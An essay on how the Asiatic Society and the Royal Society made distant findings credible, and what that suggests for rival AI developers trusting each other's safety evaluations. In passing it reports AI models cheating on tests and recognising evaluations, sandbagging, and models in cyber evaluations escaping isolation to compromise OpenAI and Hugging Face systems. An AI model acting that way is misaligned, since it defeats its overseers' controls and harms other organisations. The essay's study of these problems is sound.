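# Learned societies, peer-reviewed journals and trust in AI safety evaluations: can the Asiatic Society's model work among rival developers?

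## What is a safety evaluation, and why would rival AI developers need to trust each other's?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, run these tests on their own models and use the results to decide what to release and with what protections. They usually publish the results in a system card, the report that comes out with a new model. They withhold the model's inner workings, much of the method and many of the test questions, so a competitor reading the card largely has to trust the developer's account.

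A learned society is a membership body of scholars that holds meetings, keeps records and publishes its members' work. From 1784, the Asiatic Society in Calcutta used these methods to make findings believable to readers who could not check them. AI developers face a version of the same problem. Whether a similar body could help them depends first on what an evaluation result is and why a competitor would want to rely on one.

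*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the literature on evaluation methods, separates tests of capability (what a model can do when testers push it to its limit) from tests of propensity (what it tends to do by default). Capability tests depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get the model's best performance. A model that fails a hacking task when asked once may pass when it can run code, read the error messages and try again. Passing a test therefore shows that the model has the capability, but failing may only mean that the testers did not find a way to elicit it.

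### One evaluation, from task to verdict

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI tested a forthcoming model, Astra, for dangerous skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can use tools, without human help, to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

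Testing a model on real hospitals and power grids would be too dangerous, so testers use substitute tasks. OpenAI's framework includes automated tests of this kind, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the level. Testers are supposed to use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available software for letting it act. Even so, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. The scores are reported to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper tests by human experts before it makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, who make the final decision.

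For Astra, the public part of this process took less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out critical capabilities. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level.

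The headline result was one word on OpenAI's own scale, and OpenAI made the judgement. An admission of danger is easier to believe than an all-clear because it obliges the developer to add safeguards, though it also advertises the model's power. A competitor would still want to see the underlying scores before relying on either verdict, and those scores depend on how the test is run. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of solving any given hacking task on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If the testers allow one attempt per task, they will report a success rate of about 10%. If they allow ten attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected rate for the same model on the same tasks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

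Before relying on such a number, a rival would need to know at least the following:

- Which version of the model the testers used. A low score from a version that refuses dangerous requests may reflect the refusals and reveal little about ability.
- How hard they tried: the tools, the settings, the number of attempts, the time and the computing budget. Even the wording matters, since Grey and Segerie note that trivial changes in the format of a prompt can move a score.
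- What the tasks were, and whether the model had already met them in its training data (contamination).
- Who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded, and whether anyone checked for cheating. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them.
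- Whether this model recognised the test, since evaluation awareness may change how it behaves.
- How the developer chose the pass mark, and whether it did so before seeing the scores.
- Which other tests the developer ran and left out of the system card.

### Honesty, validity and replication

A competitor can have three kinds of doubt about a result, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

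Honesty here means that the developer ran the test as it describes. An outsider with access to the logs could check much of this without judging whether the test was a good one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar annual outside check in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A third party reviews whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could pass every year with tests that measure the wrong thing.

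Validity is whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives an example. Experts may believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from building a biological weapon. Developers then test whether a model can supply that skill. If it cannot, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the experts are right. A fuller simulation, in which novices work through a core sequence of steps with and without the model's help, avoids that assumption but takes far more time and labour. A test can also lose validity if the model performs differently under test than in real use, a possibility OpenAI lists as a research concern. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model underperforms strategically.

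Replication means having somebody else repeat a test independently to see whether they get the same result. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety practices, are well suited to this. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits it to bringing in such testers where it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". According to Axios, outside researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on use, and cannot run large or thorough tests before release. If they get a lower score than the developer did, they may just have had less time. Agreement among testers also does not show that a test is sound, since ten laboratories can get the same figure from questions that the model had memorised.

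Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. The doubts about independence are easy to understand because evaluators audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them, according to CalMatters in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

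### Why a competitor's results matter

AI companies have reason to care whether a rival's safety results are true, partly because their own rules take rivals' conduct into account.

OpenAI's framework allows it to lower the safeguards it requires in a given risk area if another frontier developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and offer evidence that it has done so. OpenAI cannot meet these conditions without knowing how capable a competitor's model is and how well its protections work. The clause dates from April 2025 and drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules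 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework.

Anthropic's policy also depends on competitors, but in a different way. Until February 2026 it committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because, it argued, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". (The change was less abrupt than it looks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company, points out that earlier versions had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.) The version in effect since July 2026 has an appendix of commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. They concern "highly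 capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of that kind, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will delay until it can.

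A third commitment is weaker. If a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

The two policies have different consequences when a company lacks information about its rivals. If OpenAI cannot confirm what a rival has done, it keeps its safeguards as they are. If Anthropic cannot confirm that its rivals are safe, it has no duty to match them and wait, although it says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. Under Anthropic's terms, a rival with excellent safety practices that it cannot credibly demonstrate has the same effect as a careless one. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether one of these situations has arisen, and that it will then have to rely on its own judgement.

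Other companies have such clauses too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The study found that several of the twelve measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises the related worry that other companies may use Anthropic's change of course as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but observes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. If each developer sets its safeguards partly by what it believes about the others, an error in one company's published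 results can spread to the rest.

A developer can also use a rival's results more directly in its own testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one common method is to show that a new model scores consistently lower than an earlier model already judged safe enough to release. If the earlier model belongs to another company, the argument for releasing the new one relies partly on that company's judgement.

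An accident at one developer can also harm other companies. During internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, models running with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presents the incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Competitors also have selfish reasons for concern, because the next accident may affect their own servers and any law that follows will probably bind every developer, including the careful ones.

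Developers are also under pressure to release first, which can shorten testing. Axios found that outside testers sometimes get days instead of weeks. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses a month to any rival that does not, and it cannot easily tell from a system card which rivals tested thoroughly. Credible results would not end the race, but they would let a careful developer see whether its rivals were being as careful.

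### Publishing, vouching and certifying

Learned societies have long published research in journals. Many journals came to rely on peer review, also called refereeing, in which other experts judge a paper before publication. Whether this could help AI developers depends on a distinction between three acts that readers easily confuse.

Publishing a result means putting it on record under its author's name, where others can read and criticise it. Vouching for an author means telling readers that this person is known, competent and honest, while the author remains responsible for the result. A body that certifies a result goes further. It formally declares that the result meets a stated standard, and its own reputation suffers if the result turns out to be wrong.

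Releasing a system card is a form of publishing, though an unusual one because the developer is both author and publisher. Vouching is rarer, but Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports show what it might be based on. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests, incentives to be candid, no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly on the reasoning in a nearly unredacted report, which goes further than vouching for the people who wrote it, but does not ask them to repeat the tests. Certification of Astra would have meant a body other than OpenAI examining the evidence and stating, against a published standard, whether the model had reached the Critical level.

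In its policy, Anthropic envisages standards bodies or auditors reviewing developers' safety arguments and holding them to a high standard by voluntary means. The company has begun to set up outside review, but it writes that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice" and describes its attempt as an experiment.

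## How did the Asiatic Society get distant scholars to believe one another, and where did it fail?

On 15 January 1784, according to the Royal Asiatic Society's *The Asiatic Society and William Jones* (2025), thirty men met in the Grand Jury Room of the Supreme Court in Calcutta. William Jones, a judge and linguist who had landed in India the previous September, had invited them. They resolved to model the Asiatic Society as closely as they could on the Royal Society of London, the scientific body founded in 1660, to which Jones had belonged since 1772.

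None of the founders was a scholar by trade. The introduction to the first volume of *Asiatick Researches* (1788) explained that every European in Bengal was a man of business with very few hours left for study. Many correspondents lived far from Calcutta. Readers in Europe were months away by sea, had usually never met the contributors, and could seldom read the Sanskrit or Persian they quoted. When a captain in Benares reported what an old book contained, a professor in Germany had to take his word or find some other reason to believe him.

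### From a letter to a printed volume

The members first looked for a patron. On 22 January thirteen of them wrote to Warren Hastings, the governor-general, and his council, who ruled Bengal for the East India Company, a chartered trading company. The council accepted, replying that it had great hopes for the Society because of "our personal knowledge of the abilities and talents" of the men who had signed. The members then offered Hastings the presidency. He declined because he lacked the time, and proposed Jones, who had planned the Society and was its president until he died in 1794.

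Jones wanted few rules. In his opening discourse he proposed weekly evening meetings to hear original papers, and a ballot on every question, with at least nine members present and two-thirds in favour. Members had to have asked to join, but beyond that he required only a love of knowledge and a zeal to promote it. This low bar mattered less because the pool of candidates was small. *The Presidential Addresses of Sir William Jones* quotes a description of the founders as the elite of Calcutta's European community, and men who sat on the same bench or council probably knew a candidate's character already.

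A paper often began as a letter. A surveyor or magistrate upcountry copied an inscription or summarised a manuscript and sent the result to the president or the secretary. Somebody read it aloud at a meeting, where anyone who knew the place or the language could object. From time to time the members chose the papers they thought worth printing and published them, under the authors' names, in *Asiatick Researches*. They hoped to preserve "little tracts and essays" that their writers would not have thought important enough to publish separately.

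This was a looser filter than the written refereeing that the Royal Society took up in the 1830s. A notice at the front of the third volume of *Asiatick Researches* shows part of how it worked. The editors had left out a journal of weather observations to make room for a long essay on Egypt and the Nile by Lieutenant Francis Wilford, which they called learned. They had also lost a short paper on the laws of Siam and did not expect a replacement, because the only Englishman among them who understood Siamese was busy. Nobody else in the Society could have checked his work on that subject.

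The members announced in the Society's first volume that they would "pass no decision, in their collective capacity" on any point of literature or philosophy, and that authors were individually responsible for their opinions. They believed that similar societies in Europe did the same. The Society vouched for a man to some degree by electing him and printing his work, but it refused to certify his findings. Jones applied the same principle to the members in February 1791, when he told them that each had a right and a duty "to decide on all points for himself".

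Vouching could extend to outsiders. The first volume included an article on trial by ordeal by Ali Ibrahim Khan, the chief magistrate of Benares. *Hindu City and Just Empire* (Chatterjee 2014) describes him as a late Mughal administrator who was also a historian, a poet and a student of legal customs. He was not a member, but Hastings passed the paper on, and the volume printed that fact under the author's name. A reader in London who had never heard of the magistrate could therefore rely on Hastings, whose name he knew.

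Jones also tried to make quotations easier to check from a distance. The first paper in the first volume is his scheme for writing Asian words in Roman letters, with one fixed symbol for each original sound. To show why scholars needed it, he cited a couplet by the Andalusian poet Ibn Zaydun, which Barthélemy d'Herbelot had praised in a French reference work and spelled out in Roman letters. Jones asked an Oxford scholar and two or three others to turn it back into Arabic. They all wrote it differently, and he thought they were all wrong. He added that a student who met one sultan's name in the best English histories might write it in Arabic in thirty-nine ways and still miss the right one. With a regular scheme, a scholar in Paris could recover the words that a correspondent in Bengal had seen and look for them in another copy.

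### Readers abroad

Booksellers in Europe did much of the distribution of *Asiatic Researches*. The Scholarly Societies Project's *Asiatic Society of Bengal* lists a German translation in four volumes (Riga, 1795–1797), a French translation of the first two volumes (1805) and two series of London reprints, one of which included all twenty volumes of the original series, which ended in 1839. By 1806 the first volume had reached a fifth edition in London. Readers could also send in questions, and the editors of the second volume hoped to get "accurate Answers" to them in India.

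The most famous claim to travel this way required little trust in its author. On 2 February 1786 Jones told the members that Sanskrit resembled Greek and Latin, in its verb roots and its grammar, more closely than accident could explain. He said all three must have come from a common source that perhaps no longer existed. Edgerton, in *Sir William Jones*, calls this the first printed statement of the basic idea of comparative linguistics. Jones had been studying Sanskrit for only about half a year, but anyone who learned the three languages could compare the verbs for himself.

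Sister societies increased the number of competent readers. Sir James Mackintosh founded the Literary Society of Bombay in 1804, and two men who had been active in the Calcutta society attended its first meeting, according to SarDesai in *Asiatic Societies of Bengal and Bombay*. French scholars founded the Société Asiatique in 1822. In 1823 Henry Thomas Colebrooke, a former president of the Calcutta society, helped found the Royal Asiatic Society in London, which ran a sealed test of cuneiform translation in 1857. The American Oriental Society followed in 1842 and the Deutsche Morgenländische Gesellschaft in 1845. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Bengal ii. Royal Asiatic Society of Bengal* traces the last four to the Calcutta model and notes that the French, American and German societies each had a journal within two years. In 1829 the London society invited those in Calcutta, Bombay and Madras to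 join it while keeping control of their own money, and Bombay and Madras agreed.

### Whose word could a judge accept?

Acquaintance among Europeans solved only part of the problem, because much of what they reported came from Indians. British judges applied Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims, and depended on pandits (Hindu scholars) and Muslim lawyers to tell them what the law was. Jones distrusted these advisers. *From Tension to Cooperation* (Gallien, 2009) quotes a letter of September 1785 in which he blamed "the villainy of the Brahmen lawyers" for making it necessary to learn Sanskrit. When he was suspicious, he made them produce the written text behind an opinion. By August 1787 he believed that they could no longer deceive the court.

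The historian Kapil Raj examined how Jones dealt with this dependence in "Refashioning Civilities, Engineering Trust" (2001). Raj builds on Steven Shapin's study of seventeenth-century England, where gentlemen accepted each other's reports of experiments largely because a gentleman's honour depended on his telling the truth. This code did not cover Indian scholars, because British officials did not count them as gentlemen of their own kind. The officials often suspected them of bending the law for whoever paid, but could not govern without them. Raj argues that Jones had to establish trust on a new basis, using what was available in Bengal, and that the reliable knowledge he sent to Europe depended on those arrangements as much as on his own learning.

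Status was one basis for trust. In March 1788 Jones proposed to the governor-general a digest of Hindu and Muslim law, to be compiled by Indian scholars. He looked for men whom their own communities already revered and who would lose their good name if caught in a falsehood. He recommended, among others, Radhakanta Sarman, a Brahmin highly regarded among the Hindus of Bengal for his learning and virtue.

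Courts also relied on oaths. They could punish a witness for swearing falsely, but an English oath might mean little to someone who did not hold it sacred. Jones, who complained to grand juries about perjury, wanted Hindus and Muslims to swear oaths that their own religions made binding.

Personal acquaintance probably mattered most. Jones spent his long vacations at Krishnanagar, a centre of Hindu learning north of Calcutta, where an elderly man named Ramlochan taught him Sanskrit grammar. Gallien finds that in his letters Jones wrote harshly about Indian lawyers as a class but warmly about the men he worked with. One letter describes a small dispute over a Sanskrit verse he had written. A Brahmin objected that Jones's word for "thirsty" could apply to water but not to learning. Jones's pandit cited an authority showing that the word could mean any ardent desire, and the others gave way.

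Rank, oaths and friendship are reasons to believe a person, but they do not test a document. Jones had a direct test, asking for the original text, but Wilford's pandit evaded it.

### The Wilford forgery

Wilford was a Hanoverian in the Company's army who surveyed the routes to Benares and later settled there. Who Was Who in Indology's *Wilford, Francis* calls him "learned, but uncritical". He believed that the Puranas, a large body of Hindu sacred books, preserved memories of Egypt and Ethiopia. His essay on the subject, *On Egypt and other countries adjacent to the Ca'li' River*, filled 175 pages of the third volume of *Asiatic Researches* in 1792. In the eighth volume, Wilford (1805) admitted that his chief pandit had forged part of the evidence.

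The trouble began when Wilford tired of reading the Puranas, which were enormous and disorderly, and delegated the work to the pandit, whom he does not name. He told the pandit to copy out every passage that bore on his interests and gave him money for assistants. He also told him stories from western mythology and ancient history so that he would know what to look for. The pandit kept the assistants' money, found that he could not do the work alone, and began to compose legends from what he remembered of the Puranas and what he had heard from Wilford. Wilford had started out marvelling at how closely Hindu legends matched western ones, but some of what he was now reading came from the stories he had told the pandit.

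For some years he translated the extracts as an exercise and did not compare them with the originals. Then Jones urged him to publish. Wilford told the pandit that he would first check every extract against the manuscripts, and the pandit cheerfully agreed. He had several months to prepare, and three kinds of forgery to hide:

- Some legends were genuine except for the name of a country. He rubbed out the original name and wrote in Egypt, or Sweta, the "White Island" of Hindu legend. He did this in his own manuscript, in Wilford's, and in those of the college at Benares, where Wilford had found him a post.
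- He had changed other legends more heavily. Indian books consisted of loose leaves, and an old one often had a few new leaves in place of lost ones, so he took out one or two and slipped in his own.
- The largest group he had written from memory. For these he composed two whole sections, 12,000 lines in all, and passed them off as parts of Puranas whose real text was so scarce that people generally thought it lost.

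Wilford made his comparison and was satisfied.

When Wilford first told Jones of the discoveries, Jones refused to believe that India and Egypt had been in contact so early. He warned Wilford that enthusiasm might have misled him, told him not to rely on what Brahmins said aloud, and asked for the written passages. Wilford sent them. Jones read them alone and then with a pandit, and wrote back that he was fully satisfied. But he had read only extracts. He found several of the most important legends in his own incomplete set of the Puranas, and learned pandits told him that they knew the outlines of most of the others. He took the rest on trust. He then printed remarks in support of the essay, and Wilford later conceded that one passage in them might suggest a fuller comparison than anyone had made.

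Both checks were serious, but both relied on material that the forger had supplied or could get at. Wilford gave notice of his test, then compared the extracts with manuscripts that had been altered. Jones checked a sample, but the pandit had included as much truth as he could to avoid quick detection. The other pandits Jones consulted recognised the legends in outline because many were real. Often the only false part was the name of the country, on which Wilford's whole argument depended. Few members could have repeated the work, since it required Sanskrit and access to the books.

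Jones also had reasons to welcome the result. Weech (2020), in *Systems of Religion and Morality*, cites the historian Thomas Trautmann's view that Jones's entire project was a rational defence of the Bible, built from the materials of Oriental scholarship. One of the pandit's inventions was a Hindu account of Noah and his three sons, supposedly from the Padma Purana, which contained none of it. In the address that opens the third volume of *Asiatick Researches*, Jones told the members he believed that the first Egyptians and the original Hindus were the same people. Wilford's essay, later in the same volume, seemed to prove this.

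Wilford uncovered the fraud himself. He was about to publish another essay, which identified the White Island with Britain, when he compared his extracts with the manuscripts once more. Wherever the island's name appeared, the handwriting was slightly different and the paper looked stained. He held a page up to the light and saw that someone had erased a word and covered the place with size, a thin glue. He then found the same marks in the manuscripts behind the Egypt essay. A reader who had only the printed volume could not have seen these alterations.

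When Wilford confronted him, the pandit brought ten Brahmins to swear, by what was most sacred in their religion, that the extracts were genuine. Wilford refused to let them. Knowing the pandit personally had protected him no better than an oath would have. He had trusted the pandit because the man was blunt and argued with him steadily about religion, while he thought other Indians tended to give way. Wilford had treated him as a spiritual teacher and given his family presents at festivals.

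Wilford seems to have confessed because he feared for his reputation. He wrote to his friends at once to secure "the credit of the first" disclosure, and was horrified by the thought that someone might discover the forgery after his death. He had good reason to worry, because the Society held authors responsible for their own work. But his correction came after Jones had died unaware of the fraud, and a London selection by Jones, Eliot and colleagues, *Dissertations and miscellaneous pieces relating to the history and antiquities*, had carried Wilford's name on its title page since 1796. The Society as a body had never endorsed the essay, so it had no endorsement to withdraw.

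Wilford did not give up his theories. He maintained that the forgeries had not misled scholars in their general conclusions, and went on to argue that Britain was the Hindus' holy land in the West. But his practice did improve. He prepared two copies of his supporting passages, one for the Society and one for the Company's college at Fort William in Calcutta, so that others could examine them. In the tenth volume of *Asiatic Researches*, he corrected his account of the traveller Pran Puri's journeys and admitted that he had seldom met the man.

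Colebrooke suggested a better defence against forgery in the same volume as the confession. In an essay on the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, he asked how one could know that such books were genuine. Old commentaries explained the text word by word, indexes listed the hymns, and writers all over India quoted passages in their own works. A forger who inserted a new passage would have to alter all of these to match, including copies in libraries he had never visited.

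Jones could also make the opposite mistake and reject a genuine text. In 1771, long before the Society existed, he declared that the Zend-Avesta, a collection of Zoroastrian scriptures published by the French traveller Anquetil-Duperron, was a modern forgery. His opinion prevailed for more than two decades, according to *Forgeries, Falsifications, Fictions, Fälschungen?*, whereas the forged legends about Egypt stood uncorrected for thirteen years. The same paper finds that deceptions like the one practised on Wilford were much rarer than the fear of them.

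### How Prinsep read the Brahmi script

The Society's best-known success came in the 1830s and depended on evidence that no single assistant could control. James Prinsep, the Society's secretary, tested metals at the Calcutta mint. In 1832 he began to edit the *Journal of the Asiatic Society of Bengal*. It was a private concern at first, as Banglapedia's *Asiatic Society* explains, and the Society took it over about ten years later. The journal came out monthly, while the volumes of *Asiatick Researches* could be years apart, so a reader could answer a conjecture while its author was still working on it.

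Scholars had long been unable to read the script now called Brahmi, which appears on ancient pillars and rocks across India, although in 1801 the Society had printed copies of the inscriptions on a pillar at Delhi. In 1834 Prinsep sorted the signs on a pillar at Allahabad, using a new copy by an army engineer, T. S. Burt. Each basic sign recurred with a small set of added strokes, which suggested consonants with vowel marks, as in later Indian scripts. J. Stevenson, a missionary in western India, identified a few letters by their likeness to a later script that scholars could already read. In 1836 Christian Lassen, a Sanskrit scholar in Bonn, read the name of King Agathocles on a coin with Greek on one side and Brahmi on the other.

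The breakthrough came from many short inscriptions that Captain Edward Smith had copied from the stone railings of a Buddhist monument at Sanchi, in central India. Prinsep saw that nearly all of them ended in the same two signs. He reasoned in the *Journal* for June 1837 that a few words on each piece of a railing probably recorded who had paid for it. The two signs could then spell *danam*, "gift", and the sign that usually stood just before them could be *sa*, the suffix meaning "of". That gave him the letters for d, n and s. He could then begin to read the donors' names, which gave him more letters, and he soon had most of the alphabet.

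Prinsep then tested the same values on the Delhi pillar, where they produced an opening formula in which a king named Piyadasi, "Beloved of the Gods", addressed his subjects. Prinsep's Sanskrit was limited, and he worked through the texts with a pandit named Kamalakanta. He printed his alphabet and his translations, so readers could try the alphabet on inscriptions he had never seen.

They could also correct him. Prinsep first took Piyadasi for a king of Ceylon with a similar title. George Turnour, a civil servant in Ceylon who was studying the island's Buddhist chronicles, found a passage that identified Piyadasi as the Indian emperor Ashoka, and the *Journal* published the correction within months. In 1838 Prinsep compared copies of rock inscriptions from Girnar in the west and Dhauli in the east, more than a thousand kilometres apart, and found that they carried largely the same edicts.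 The edicts mentioned Greek kings whose dates historians already knew, which placed Ashoka in the third century BC.

Wilford probably knew more Sanskrit than Prinsep, and there is no reason to think he was less honest. But Prinsep's inscriptions stood in the open, and several people had copied them independently. To deceive him as the pandit had deceived Wilford, a forger would have had to recarve rocks and pillars across the subcontinent. An error in Prinsep's reading would also have been easy to detect, because a wrong value for one letter would have turned words into nonsense at Delhi, Sanchi and Girnar. Each new forged legend about Egypt, by contrast, made Wilford's theory look stronger.

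### Outsiders, patrons and empire

The Society had no Indian members for its first forty-five years. Jones's opening discourse left the members to decide later whether to enrol "learned natives", contrary to Gallien's claim that the Society's procedures ruled Indians out. They did not do so until 1829, when, according to Banglapedia, they elected five: Prasanna Kumar Thakur, Dwarkanath Tagore, Shibchandra Das, Rasamoy Datta and Ram Kamal Sen. The Society chose its first Indian president, the scholar Rajendralal Mitra, in 1885.

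The Bombay branch excluded Indians for longer. In 1840 Maneckji Cursetji, a Bombay philanthropist, joined the Royal Asiatic Society while visiting London, and his membership entitled him to use any of its branches. SarDesai writes that the Bombay branch therefore had to admit him, and that it reluctantly admitted other Indians too.

Jones wanted contributions from Indian scholars. In 1785 he suggested printing an invitation in Persian and Hindi, and perhaps awarding a yearly medal for the best essay. But British authors rarely named the Indians they relied on. Gallien observes that they usually cited "Brahmans" in general, as a sign of authenticity. Readers could not judge the reliability of an unnamed source or write to him with a question.

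The exclusion was unjust, and it also made the Society's checking worse, because many of the people who knew the texts best were absent when members heard a paper and decided whether to print it. Indian members might not have caught Wilford's pandit, since the scholars Jones consulted did not, but they could have contested John Bentley's essay on Hindu astronomy, also in the eighth volume of *Asiatic Researches*. Many Hindus dated the astronomer Varahamihira to about AD 499. Bentley moved him to the eleventh century and attributed the general opinion of the Hindus to "vanity, ignorance, and credulity". Modern historians place Varahamihira in the sixth century.

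The Society also owed much to the East India Company. The government gave it the library that British forces had seized from Tipu Sultan, the defeated ruler of Mysore, and the land for its building, which opened in 1808. Governors-general served as its patrons, and many of its early members were Company officials. SarDesai notes that the Society's archives contain frequent disclaimers of such links. Hastings had been more open about the benefits, writing in a letter printed in London in 1785 that knowledge gained from a conquered people was "useful to the state" because it won their affection and "lessens the weight of the chain".

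Later critics took him at his word. Edward Said argued in *Orientalism* (1978) that European scholarship on the East was tied to European domination of it. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn described the British as conquering an "epistemological space", in which Indians supplied information and the British classified it and turned it into knowledge of India. Sisir Kumar Das, who studied the Company's college at Fort William, observed that an Indian teacher knew he was better at Indian languages than his European master but remained a tool in the master's hands.

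Trautmann replies by separating the history of knowledge, which includes Jones's work on the Indo-European languages, from the history of the racial hatred later attached to the word "Aryan". According to the University of California Press's summary of his book *Aryans and British India*, the early Orientalists believed the common origin of the languages made Indians and Britons members of one family. In the nineteenth century a new "race science" attacked the Orientalists' authority. On this account, a discovery made by servants of an empire could be awkward for the empire's later defenders.

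Raj does not deny the inequality that critics describe, but he rejects the picture of Europeans extracting raw information from passive informants. In his account, Indian scholars had their own methods, standards and interests, and both sides changed as they worked together. Gallien reaches a similar conclusion from Jones's letters and calls the master-slave model reductive.

These replies are persuasive about how people made the knowledge, but they leave much of the criticism unanswered. The British still decided who could join, what to print and whose name went on it. That power did not reliably get them the truth. Wilford paid his pandit, found him a post and could disgrace him, yet the pandit deceived him for years. But even a reader hostile to the East India Company can test Prinsep's alphabet on the stone inscriptions.

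### What made belief reasonable

When distant readers had good reason to believe a report, most of these conditions held:

- The author signed the work and stood to lose a reputation if it proved false.
- Somebody the reader already trusted vouched for the author. This got honest strangers a hearing, though it could not expose a forged page.
- Other people could inspect the evidence itself, in a notation they shared, and neither the author nor an assistant controlled every copy.
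- Checkers chose what to compare, and nobody with an interest in the result had time to prepare the material for them.
- Some readers had the skill to find a mistake, no stake in the conclusion, and a right to be heard. The Society did worst here, since it kept out most of the people who knew the sources.
- Objections and corrections could appear quickly, in the same place as the original claim.
- The Society said plainly what its approval meant, and did not present a printed paper as a proven one.
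- Patrons paid for premises, a library and continuous records, at some cost to the Society's independence.

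## What did journals and refereeing add, and did they certify results?

A printed journal made work available to strangers, not just to people who attended a meeting in Calcutta or received a letter from the author. Each subscriber got the same text under the same name and date, and could still look it up decades later, even if the author no longer stood by it.

The date mattered because scholars cared who had found something first. An author whose claim was already in print could prove priority without relying on anyone's memory. Some academies also accepted sealed notes as proof. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, writes that around 1800 a naturalist could establish priority with a lecture, a pamphlet, a newspaper article or a book. By 1900 researchers had to publish in a reputable journal to get credit, which gave them a strong reason to disclose their work. A company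 that profits from its secrets has less to gain from disclosing work in return for credit than a professor who needs a reputation.

### The Royal Society declines to give an opinion

Print also exposed mistakes to people who wished the author or the society ill. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist, actor and apothecary who had failed to get elected to the Royal Society, published a mocking review of its works. He picked out weak papers from the *Philosophical Transactions* going back to its first year, 1665. One described how hunters in Ceylon caught waterfowl by wading in up to their necks with clay pots over their heads and pulling the birds under by the feet, and Hill mocked it by pretending to suggest improvements.

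The attack hurt because readers assumed that the Society had approved whatever the *Transactions* printed. But Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, had started the journal as a private venture, and later secretaries edited it in a private capacity. In 1752 the Society took it over, and the members of its Council served as a Committee of Papers, which worked from abstracts and was supposed to vote by secret ballot without discussion.

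The Society also began to state, in a notice at the front of every part, that its established rule was "never to give their opinion, as a body, upon any subject". Publication meant only that the committee had found the subject important, unusual or well treated. The facts and the reasoning "must still rest on the credit or judgment of their respective authors".

The Royal Society's disclaimer protected it when a paper turned out to be wrong, and made it harder for inventors to use its name to promote their schemes. The Academy of Sciences in Paris, by contrast, issued official reports on patents and discoveries, so a learned society could certify findings if it wanted to. The Royal Society's disclaimer was thirty-six years old when *Asiatick Researches* first appeared with a similar one, and Jones, as a fellow, had probably read it many times. The Royal Society kept printing its disclaimer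 until 1957.

### From signed reports to secret ones

In 1830 two fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Bozzi Granville, published separate attacks on how the Society was run. Both criticised the way the Committee of Papers reached its decisions. Granville argued that science had become too specialised for a committee of twenty-one, whose members were seldom all present, to judge every paper it received.

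As a remedy, William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, proposed in 1831 that two fellows read each paper and write a signed report, which the Society would publish in its new journal, the *Proceedings*. Louisiane Ferlier recounts in *Referee Reports* that he thought the reports might be "more interesting than the memoirs themselves". She dates the Society's structured system of assessment to December 1831.

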